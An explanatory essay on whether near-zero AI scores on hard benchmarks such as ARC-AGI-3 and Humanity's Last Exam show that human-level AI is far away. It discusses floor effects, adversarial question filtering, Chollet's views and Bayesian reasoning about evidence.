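# Whether an unsolved hard benchmark is evidence that human-level AI is far away

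## What people conclude when AI fails a hard test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and often with people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks in the reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Occasionally, people do well on a new benchmark while every AI system scores close to zero. Readers often conclude that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do or learn to do the full range of things people can, must be far away.

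Scores on hard tests can change fast. On 25 March, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle games without instructions and reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. By 3 September, an OpenAI model had reached 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). Anyone who took the 0.26% to mean that AI would need many years to do well on the test was wrong, but it is harder to say whether they were also wrong about human-level AI.

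### How a score comes about

In the plainest case a benchmark score is an average. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write it as

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

where *n* is the number of questions, *z*ᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*, and *s*(*z*) is the system's chance of getting a question of difficulty *z* right. The formula looks trivial, but it has an awkward consequence. A system can improve a great deal on questions of a certain difficulty, and if the test has no questions of that difficulty, the score stays where it was. Sun and colleagues prove that in the worst case no amount of re-running the benchmark will bring such an improvement to light.

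An invented example makes this concrete. Take a test of 100 questions, all equally hard, with a difficulty of 8 on some scale of ability. An AI system starts at ability 0 and gains 2 points every six months, never speeding up or slowing down. A standard formula from the theory of mental testing, which Sun and colleagues also use, gives the chance of a right answer as 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). The expected scores are then:

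| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Score out of 100 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 |

For the whole first year the score stays between 0 and 2, even though the system is improving as fast as it ever will. This is a floor effect, in which scores are so close to zero that the test cannot detect differences or improvement. On an easier test, with 100 questions of difficulty 2, the score would have risen from 12 to 88 over the same year. Floor effects are an old problem outside AI, and a research-methods text from Taylor & Francis warns that they may lead to the false conclusion that an intervention has not worked. A year of AI research is an intervention in this sense.

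By month 36 the test has the opposite problem. Any two good systems will both score in the high nineties, so nobody can tell from the result which is better. Researchers call this saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues found it in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level that anyone seems able to reach. When the top models have similar scores that aren't near that limit, and are perhaps very low, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation and note that later advances in AI may end it.

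Scoring rules are often less transparent than an average of right answers. At its launch, ARC-AGI-3 used a score that divided the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squared the result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that an AI that took 100 moves to finish a level the person finished in 10 would get 1% for it, not 10%. So a score below 1% doesn't necessarily mean that the AI completed fewer than 1% of the levels.

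The other half of the comparison is the human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a good baseline requires a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who get the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI. Few baselines come close to this standard, and the headline figure can mislead. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, "100%" means that at least two people, out of a panel of around ten, completed each game. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. That is still far better than the AI systems of March 2026 managed, but the 100% figure supports only the claim that some people can do what AI cannot, which is weaker than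 the claim that people in general can.

### Three conclusions from one score

In June 2024 the best score on the original ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, was 34%. In a post that month, ARC Prize (2024) concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for human-level AI) "remains unsolved", that progress toward it "has stalled", and that regulators were acting on "the wrong assumption that AGI is imminent". People who write about failed tests often treat these three conclusions as one, though they need quite different evidence.

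If human-level AI can by definition do what people can do, then a single task that ordinary people can do and today's AI cannot is enough to show that today's AI is not human-level. This follows almost by deduction and requires only a fair test and a sound human baseline, with no assumption about the speed of research.

Showing that progress has stalled takes at least two measurements on a test that can register change between them. The 2024 post gave two scores, 20% at the start and 34% four to five years later, and added that the pace was slowing. It also acknowledged that most other benchmarks were saturating rapidly, but set them aside as tests of memorization only. The evidence for a stall therefore depended on the claim that this one test measured general intelligence and the others did not. Scores on this test soon rose too, and the foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) records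 53.5% in the competition that the post announced.

To conclude that human-level AI is many years away, one also needs a rate of progress, an account of everything that remains to be done, and some reason to think the rate will hold, and a score near zero provides none of these.

In the invented example, suppose that ordinary people score 90 on the test and, generously, that the test covers the last ability AI lacks. At month 12 the system scores 2, so the first conclusion, that it is not human-level, is true. The second, that progress has stalled, is false, because the system's ability has doubled in the past six months. The third, that human-level AI is far away, is also false, because the system will overtake people about a year and a half later.

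The real case of ARC-AGI-3 settles only two of the three conclusions. AI was not human-level in March 2026, and by September it was clear that progress had not stalled. The third conclusion, that human-level AI is far away, is still open, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explicitly declines to call the new model AGI. It points out that the games have closed-ended rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

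### Far in what sense, and from what

The Decoder reported at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that its creators see scores below 1% as showing "just how far" AI remains from human-like adaptability. "Far" could mean at least three things in this claim.

"Far away" could mean years, which is how most readers will understand it and what matters for planning. It could also mean the number of ideas researchers have yet to find, as in the 2024 post's slogan that new ideas are needed. Or it could mean the gap in scores, which is 99.74 percentage points in this case.

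Neither a missing idea nor a gap in scores reliably indicates how long progress will take. A missing idea may turn up next month or in thirty years. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the idea that mattered most for the original ARC-AGI test was test-time reasoning, in which a model uses computation to work on a problem before it answers. AI developers were demonstrating it within months of the post that said progress had stalled. Scores also rise at very different rates. The best result on the original test rose 14 points between 2020 and the middle of 2024, while the best result on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than 60 points in under six months, even by the less favourable of the two measurements.

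Putting many tests on a common scale helps compare AI systems, but it does not show how to convert points on that scale into years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which builds such a scale, acknowledges that it is unclear what a "capabilities score" of 3 means. Burnell and colleagues likewise say it remains unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities. Below, "distance" means years unless stated otherwise.

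Judging how far away human-level AI is also requires defining it. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. Two of them, or close variants, are enough to show why settling on one is difficult.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans, and so can handle problems its developers did not anticipate. On this definition, skill at any particular job proves little, because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

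Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The definition of human-level AI can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, and the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date was 2047. Grace and colleagues call the gap of about 70 years surprising, since a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. They suspect that the wording produced much of the gap, but say they do not know. The forecasts are three years old and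 had already moved a good deal since the previous year's survey, but the warning still applies that "many years away" may reflect the question as much as the technology. Sarma and colleagues agree that definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement over dates, but add that people who share both a definition and the same information still differ widely.

The definition of human-level AI also determines how directly a failed test bears on the question. A system that cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game does not meet the learning definition. Under the jobs definition, the same failure does not by itself show that AI falls short, because no job consists of playing abstract puzzle games. It would also have to be true that people use the same ability in some jobs and that AI cannot do those jobs without it.

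### How much a failure should move anyone

Probability theory has a rule for weighing an observation that does not settle a question outright. Choose a cut-off, say ten years, and call human-level AI "near" if it arrives before then and "far" if it does not. Let "fail" stand for the observation that AI systems score close to zero on some test. Bayes' rule, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls its odds form, is then

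$$\frac{P(\text{far}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{near}\mid\text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{far})}{P(\text{near})}\times\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{far})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{near})}$$

The left side is the odds that human-level AI is far away, given the failure. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the failure was known. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure if human-level AI is far away divided by its probability if human-level AI is near. A ratio of 2 would turn even odds into two to one, and a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged.

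Failure on a hard test is evidence that human-level AI is far away only to the extent that the failure is more probable if human-level AI is far away than if it is near. People who cite a low score usually consider only the first of these probabilities, which is high because today's systems would of course fail hard tests if human-level AI were far away. But the failure may be just as probable if human-level AI is five years away, since today's systems would still fail at some things that people can do.

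How strongly a failed test suggests that human-level AI is far away depends on how one describes the failure. A near-zero score in the week of a test's release can be much weaker or stronger evidence than a near-zero score after well-funded laboratories have spent three years trying to raise it.

An advantage of the rule is that people who start from different odds can still agree on the ratio. In medicine, they can often find it by counting how many sick and how many healthy patients test positive. Nobody can do that here, because human-level AI has not yet arrived, so there are no past arrivals for which to count the failed tests that came before. People have to estimate the ratio from arguments and the record of earlier tests, and those who have thought about it fall into roughly four camps.

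Some people, including the designers of the ARC-AGI tests, think that when AI fails at something people find easy, it lacks an ability that more of the same research may not supply. Others reply that the makers of hard tests choose tasks because current AI gets them wrong, so a low initial score was almost certain whether human-level AI was near or far. A third group denies that benchmarks measure how far away human-level AI is at all. They can cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness in the real world. A fourth group thinks the trend across many benchmarks does indicate how far away human-level AI is, but that failure on a single one indicates very little.

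## The view that failure reveals a missing ability

People who think a failed test reveals a missing ability tend to draw on the work of François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts by criticizing the field for measuring skill at particular tasks. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a task by building enough knowledge into a system or training it on enough examples. The skill is real, but it is a poor predictor of how well the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

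Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize, which he launched with the businessman Mike Knoop, spells out what the efficiency is relative to. Priors are what a system knows about a task before it meets it, and experience is the relevant new information it picks up on the way. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far the task departs from anything the system has already covered. If we fix the level of skill to be reached and ignore the weights that the 2019 paper gives to different tasks, the idea comes to

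$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two systems learn to sort recycling equally well, one from ten examples and the other from ten million. They have the same skill, but by this measure the first is far more intelligent. The difference will matter when the council changes the sorting rules and both systems have to learn again.

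The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on this view in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024). Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text, were scoring 95% on a benchmark of school maths problems, and Patel thought this must require reasoning. Chollet replied that "reasoning" covers two different things. A model can find a stored template that fits the problem and put in the new numbers, or it can assemble a new procedure from pieces it already has. He thought LLMs did only the first. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He said the models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, because those are common online, but failed at nine. A model that had learned the general method would handle all three shifts equally well.

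Chollet still thought LLMs could be useful. He told Patel that memorization could automate almost anything, as long as the work never changes. But work does change, and he argued that no amount of training can cover situations that have not come up yet.

### A puzzle nobody has seen before

Chollet's remedy was a test on which skill gained from prior training should help very little. Each puzzle is meant to have a new rule, and working it out takes only what psychologists call core knowledge: what counts as an object, how to count, what symmetry is, and how things fall and bounce. People are born with some of this knowledge and, according to Chollet, have the rest by the age of four. ARC Prize also keeps language out of the puzzles, because a question in English favours whoever has studied English.

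A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, which range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. Here is a very small invented one, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

| Row | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 6 |
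| Middle | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 2 0 0 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 5 0 0 | 5 0 0 | 0 0 7 |

Nobody tells the solver the rule. In the first example the 3 moves from the top of its column to the bottom, which would fit "move down two rows". In the second example the 4 moves down only one row because the 5 is in the way, which rules that out and leaves something like "fall until you hit something". In the test grid, the 2 therefore drops to the bottom row and the 6 comes to rest on the 7, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 6 and 2 0 7. The solver has to produce the whole grid rather than choose from a list of answers.

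*PotARCin* (2026), a study of what high scores on these puzzles mean, matches the puzzle format to Chollet's definition, with the example pairs as the experience and the rule as the new skill. In this case the solver acquires the skill from two examples.

Patel raised the worry that people see coloured shapes while an LLM gets a string of digits. Chollet had a decent answer, which was that an LLM trained on some of the puzzles does fine on slight variations of them, so it can read the grids and represent the rules. It struggles when the rule is unfamiliar.

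He also pointed to the best LLM-based entry of the time, built by Jack Cole, which solved about 35% of the puzzles. Cole's small model had trained on millions of generated puzzles, and it trained briefly on each test puzzle before answering it. Without that last step, Chollet said, such a model would get 1% or 2%. This is good evidence for his diagnosis, because most of the model's score depended on adapting to each new puzzle. But it also counts against the conclusion that the missing ability was far off, since Cole had already supplied some of it with a model roughly a thousandth the size of the leading ones.

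Chollet acknowledged to Patel that a developer with hundreds of millions of generated puzzles would eventually cover enough of the test for a model to score highly through memorization, even if it lacked the ability the test was meant to detect.

### From "not yet" to "far away"

The argument that a failing system is not human-level takes three lines:

1. Human-level AI would solve these puzzles about as well as people do.
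2. This system does not.
3. Therefore this system is not human-level AI.

The argument is valid, but passing the benchmark would not show that a system is human-level, as Chollet has often stressed. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he calls the benchmark a research tool and denies that it is an "acid test" for AGI.

Critics have mostly disputed his definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that the puzzles may measure skill at that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Neither point undermines the three-line argument. People can solve these puzzles, so human-level AI must be able to solve them too, whether or not the puzzles measure general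 intelligence.

The objections bite when someone moves on to distance, which takes at least three more premises:

4. The system fails because it lacks a general ability, and not because of some peculiarity of the puzzles.
5. Bigger models and more data will not supply that ability, so someone has to come up with a new idea.
6. New ideas of this kind come slowly.

ARC Prize's June 2024 slogan that progress had stalled rests on all three premises. The slogan headed the announcement of a million-dollar competition, which came out together with Patel's interview. The announcement and the interview contain arguments for each premise.

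Chollet's evidence on the fourth was the work on unfamiliar rules. On the fifth, he could point out that scores had barely risen over several generations of LLMs, each far larger than the last, while simple programs that tried combinations of operations by brute force had done much better years earlier. He argued that an LLM is a very large curve fitted to its training data, and that it generalizes well only near that data. People combine this sort of pattern matching, which psychologists call System 1, with deliberate search, called System 2, in which they put together a procedure, check it against the examples and try again. Chollet told Patel that AI had all the tools for System 1 and "almost nothing for System 2".

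The case for expecting slow progress was mostly about changes in the AI industry. Leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, and LLMs had drawn in the money and the researchers. Chollet thought OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years in this way. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also saw LLMs as a diversion, and Freethink quotes him calling them an "off-ramp" on the path to human-level intelligence. Knoop expected the puzzles to take years to solve and said the argument that progress had stalled would only get stronger as time passed.

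Knoop is right that a test becomes more telling the longer it goes unsolved, but only if people are seriously trying to beat it. In the same interview, he said that very few of the people he asked had heard of the test. Chollet said the big laboratories had tried it, got bad results and published nothing. The four years of low scores are therefore weaker evidence than they would have been with a million dollars on offer.

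Their complaint about secrecy also weakens their argument. If laboratories no longer publish their ideas, an outsider who sees a low score cannot tell whether an idea is missing or merely unpublished. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the cost limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. Chollet attributed the score to o3 searching through possible chains of reasoning while it works on a puzzle. He noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted at research on the same idea in June 2023, a year before the claim that progress had stalled.

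Chollet thought the fifth premise held up fairly well. He wrote that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to o3's score, and that the result showed that "architecture is everything". But OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much that helped. The sixth premise, though, had failed for this particular idea.

The disagreement had been explicit beforehand. Patel reported that his more optimistic friends also thought scaling was not enough and that LLMs needed some form of System 2, but they expected developers to add it fairly easily within a couple of years. Chollet answered that it was "the hard part", and that time would tell. *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, a forum post responding to the interview, also treats System 2 thinking as "just work-in-progress" that might take a few years, and predicts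 that the puzzles will be solved soon. Both sides therefore saw the same gap in June 2024 but disagreed about when it would close, and the low score could not show which side was right about the timing.

### Why it matters that the puzzles are easy

When an AI system fails a doctoral exam in chemistry, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't know enough chemistry, and more training may well fix that. The ARC puzzles were meant to rule out this explanation. Chollet told Patel that LLMs had 100,000 times more knowledge than a person and still could not do what children could. The puzzles were also simple, since anyone who knew the rule could write it as a very short computer program. If a system has the knowledge, can read the question and still fails to find a simple rule, it probably lacks an ability that it would also need for many other tasks. This is the reasoning behind the claim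 that failure at an easy task points to a difference in kind.

"Easy" here means easy for people. Chollet said that ordinary people had averaged about 85%, but Patel doubted that these adults, who were online crowdworkers, were typical. Chollet also said that a five-year-old could solve more than half of the puzzles, though he offered no data for this. Patel asked why the models' lower scores should indicate a difference in kind. People vary a great deal on such puzzles, and nobody concludes that those who do badly lack general intelligence. Perhaps the models were low on the same scale as people and improving.

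People noticed long before LLMs that machines struggle with what people find easy. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His essay *The Universal Robot* describes how researchers encountered it in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot-control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

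The usual explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution has had many millions of years to refine them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and laborious. This supports part of Chollet's case. A task that seems trivial can depend on a lot of complex processing that people don't notice, so a system that fails at it may lack more than they would guess.

Moravec's paradox does not fit neatly with the rest of the case. On its standard explanation, perception is hard for machines because it takes enormous amounts of computation. Machines would then lack a resource that developers can buy without waiting for a new idea. Moravec also listed intelligence tests among the things computers do well, while Chollet describes ARC as a kind of IQ test. Both point to a mismatch between what people and machines find difficult, but they disagree about which tasks fall on which side.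 The category "easy for people, hard for machines" may well cover several unrelated shortcomings that will take very different lengths of time to fix. Face recognition was a standard example of such a task, and people now use it to unlock their phones.

After o3's result, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Such tasks could clearly still be created at the time. Early trials of the next test, ARC-AGI-2, suggested that o3 might score under 30%, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

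Under this criterion, AI can solve a benchmark, as it did the original ARC-AGI, and still not have reached human level if somebody can write another like it. This makes the view harder to refute, but it also makes a single unsolved test less informative about when human-level AI will arrive, because everyone should expect at least one unsolved test until then. How much trouble test designers have finding the next one would be more informative.

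### What a score of 3% showed in 2025

In April 2025, ARC Prize reported that the public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary people averaged 60%. One forum writer took this as clear evidence that the leading models were far below human-level general intelligence and, together with other failures, as strong evidence against AGI within the next few years.

Unlike many people who cite low scores, this writer gave a rate of progress, arguing that models were only somewhat better than those of two years earlier and would probably be only somewhat better in another two. The writer also responded well to people who expected a sudden acceleration, pointing out that their theory is compatible with any level of performance today and that people had been proposing it since long before modern AI existed.

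The best reply in the comments was about the rate of progress. Scores on the original ARC-AGI had risen sharply, and the 2024 announcement had described solving that test as on the critical path to AGI. Scores on the new test were small but rising, which is quite different from staying at zero. The writer answered that a rising graph means little unless the task measures general intelligence, and that a graph of computers improving at the board game Go would have looked just as impressive in 2017. That is a fair point about Go, but it doesn't support the writer's estimate of the rate, because the writer regarded the ARC tests as the best available measure of progress towards AGI, and the leading models had just gone from 5% to over 75% on the first of them in a year.

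Another of the writer's examples shows that it is sometimes harder than it looks to establish that AI can't do something. The writer said that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, could not play hangman, but a commenter tried it and found that it played perfectly well. The commenter blamed the writer's request for a harder word and a vaguer clue. The writer replied that another game had gone wrong without any such request, and they never settled the cause.

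The writer held that failing ARC-AGI-2 was evidence against near-term AGI, but that passing it would not be evidence of human-level intelligence. This is sound as a claim about proof, since a system that fails a necessary condition is not AGI, but one that meets it may not be AGI either. It is not quite right as a claim about how far away AGI is. If failure makes a distant AGI more likely, success must make it less likely, at least slightly. By the same rule, people who dismiss every failure as uninformative cannot consistently treat a pass as evidence that AGI is closer.

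A failure and a pass can shift an estimate by very different amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's AI would fail a certain test with probability 95% if human-level AI is far away and 80% if it is near. Someone who starts at even odds should move to a 54% chance that it is far away after seeing a failure, and to 20% after seeing a pass. A failure that almost everyone expected is weak evidence, even for people who are right about what is missing.

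### What Chollet expected, and when

Chollet has been more careful about dates than many who cite his tests. In June 2024 he gave Patel no date for AGI, only narrower predictions. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% on his puzzles within a year, and he expected there to be more software engineers in five years than there were then. Asked whether a model that did reach 80% would put AI on track for AGI, he said "quite possibly", provided its developers had not trained it on material meant to anticipate the test.

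Using 172 times the computation of its cheaper setting, o3 reached 87.5% that December. Whether this refuted Chollet depends on whether a model that searches through chains of reasoning still counts as an LLM, and on how much its training on the public puzzles contributed. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. Even in its cheaper setting, o3 cost several times the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people, but he told readers to plan for such abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed at some very easy tasks.

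His later statements still describe the gap but make a narrower claim about what has stalled. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) says that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, "has plateaued on true generalization". This claim is about one method, whereas the 2024 slogan was about progress towards AGI as a whole. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* described its new games as a way to expose the weakness in novel situations that he had been pointing to for years.

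## The view that hard tests are built to be failed

Someone who designs a test to find a weakness in AI systems will usually find one. People who doubt that a low score on a new test means much focus on how the designer chose the tasks. In adversarial selection, the designer tries candidate tasks on current systems and keeps the ones those systems get wrong. The systems would then score close to zero at launch whether human-level AI was five years away or fifty.

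In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a language technology researcher at New York University, argued that his colleagues had begun to overcorrect after several years of challenging inflated claims about language models. He called this underclaiming, which means implying that the best systems are significantly less capable than they are. He worried partly because people who underestimate AI will prepare badly for its effects.

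### How to build a test that any system fails

Bowman had in mind tests that online workers write while interacting with a model. A worker writes a question, the model answers it, and the worker tries again until the model gets one wrong. The designers reward workers for such questions and generally keep only those, so that model will score zero on the finished test.

The procedure works even if the model is very good. Consider two hypothetical models, one that gets 999 of every 1,000 reading questions right and one that gets 999 of every 1,000 wrong. If testers ask each model enough questions and keep only the ones it gets wrong, each will score 0% on its resulting test. Bowman adds that models similar to the one used for filtering should also do very badly, whatever their ability.

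A test can be built to make a person fail too. When people label sentences for language tests, a large share of their disagreements are matters of judgement rather than mistakes, so even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes differ from the majority. Someone could collect those cases into an English test on which that person scores 0%, but nobody would conclude that the person doesn't understand English.

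Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", though he leaves open whether they are useful for comparing models. Filtering with a weaker model than the one being tested avoids the guaranteed score of zero, but he warns that it can still distort scores by any amount. He also found papers that quoted scores from filtered tests without mentioning the filter, including one that used them to claim that language models ignore negation.

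### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert-level academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Specialists submitted questions with short, checkable answers, and the submission system first tried each question on several leading models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went on to human reviewers.

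The public exam now has 2,500 questions. Of the 2,158 that need no image, 45% are about mathematics, according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, and about three-quarters require an exact answer.

After that filter, the models naturally did badly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had the best launch score, 8.3%, and puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design". The scores were above zero because a model's answers can vary, so it sometimes got a question right that it had failed during filtering. For the same reason, they caution against treating small changes near zero as progress.

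The filter affects even measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Phan and colleagues found that most models were badly calibrated, with errors mostly above 70%. The models may well have been overconfident, but selection alone can produce the same result. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. On a test made only of the 100 questions it got wrong, it would still be 90% sure of each answer and would always be wrong.

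The low scores rose within weeks. Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that spends five to thirty minutes gathering information and working through a problem, compared with roughly 9% for the previous leaders. Fortune suggested that AI might now be "more than a quarter of the way" to surpassing the boundaries of human knowledge. This is the same mistake as taking 9% to mean that AI has 91% of the way to go. The 26.6% is a share of the questions that survived the filter, and a stricter or looser filter would have changed it.

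Phan and colleagues did not expect the exam to stay hard. They wrote at launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. Live Science gives the record on 12 February 2026 as 48.4%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. That was ten months ago, so the record may be higher now. How high it can go depends partly on how many of the exam's official answers are wrong.

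An article from the University of Sydney (2026) used the exam to discuss what machines lack, and argued that for large language models "language is the intelligence", with nothing beneath it. That may be true, but low scores on this exam are little evidence for it. The designers kept questions because models like these got them wrong, so the models would score low even if they had a great deal beneath the language. The article also repeats the exam creators' caution that high scores would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not alone suggest AGI.

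### Why scores on filtered tests rise quickly

Filtering can also make later progress look faster than it is. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 imagines a designer who runs a leading model on a pool of questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong. The model scores 0% on the resulting benchmark, and word spreads that language models can't do this kind of task. If the next model is no better overall but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will score 70%.

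As shash42 acknowledges, real models tend to make the same mistakes, and some questions are simply harder than others. A less extreme case still shows the effect. Imagine 1,000 questions, of which a model always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong and has an even chance on the remaining 200. On the whole pool it scores 70%. The designer runs it once and keeps the 300 questions it misses, which are the 200 hopeless ones and about 100 of the uncertain ones. A slightly better model then comes along that reliably answers all the uncertain questions but none of the hopeless ones. The results are:

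| | Whole pool | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| First model, on the run used for filtering | 70% | 0% |
| First model, run again | 70% | 17% |
| Slightly better model | 80% | 33% |

An improvement of 10 points on the whole pool becomes a jump from 0% to 33% on the filtered test, and half of that jump would have happened if the designer had run the first model again. Anyone who discounts a low launch score because of the filter should therefore also discount some of the rapid rise that follows. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.3% to 48.4%, which is too much for this effect alone to explain, since the models used for filtering scored in single figures when re-run. But the rise probably overstates how much models improved at academic questions in general.

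### Old failures cited against new models

Reported failures also go out of date. In Bowman's main example, from 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The additions fooled many of the best systems of the day but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests. Later papers, including an award-winning one from 2020, still cited the 2017 result as though it described current systems.

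Careful analysis takes time, which is part of the trouble. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. At another conference in late 2021, it was two years.

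These delays matter because models can improve greatly in the meantime. On one set of common-sense questions, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a model from 2020, got 96%. Researchers could have studied DeBERTa with much the same software. Instead, anyone reading the literature in 2021 would have found the successes of the newest models alongside the weaknesses of much older ones, and might well have concluded that the successes were not real.

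The lag is often shorter now, but scores rise faster. In February 2026, *ReThinker* gave about 25% as the state of the art on Humanity's Last Exam, citing xAI's Grok 4. The record that month was 48.4%, and deep research had already reached 26.6% a year earlier. A reader who relied on the 25% figure would have been badly out of date, even though the scores are not strictly comparable, because *ReThinker* covers only the text questions and the systems had different tools.

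Bowman proposed that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He deliberately left successes out of this rule because developers try to keep each model's abilities in the next one and fix its failures, so an old success is a better guide to current AI than an old failure.

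### Low scores as a design goal

A designer can also get low scores by choosing a kind of task that current systems are bad at, without filtering individual questions. Konwinski (2024) recommends this in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*. A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of software does what it should. Programmers often write it before the software, so it fails at first, and they use the failure to guide their work. Konwinski wanted benchmarks on which "today's best AIs will perform miserably", so that researchers would concentrate on the abilities AI lacked.

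The benchmark he took as a model was SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real problems that users have reported in open-source software. The best score at the time was 12.5%. The comparison with unit tests is a good one, but it also shows why failure is a poor guide to timing. A failed unit test shows the programmer that a feature doesn't work yet, but not how long it will take to build.

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, advises that the top model should start between 0.1% and 10% on a good benchmark, and that a benchmark where it starts at 80% is no longer useful (El Filali and Bedar, 2026, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*). He even suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

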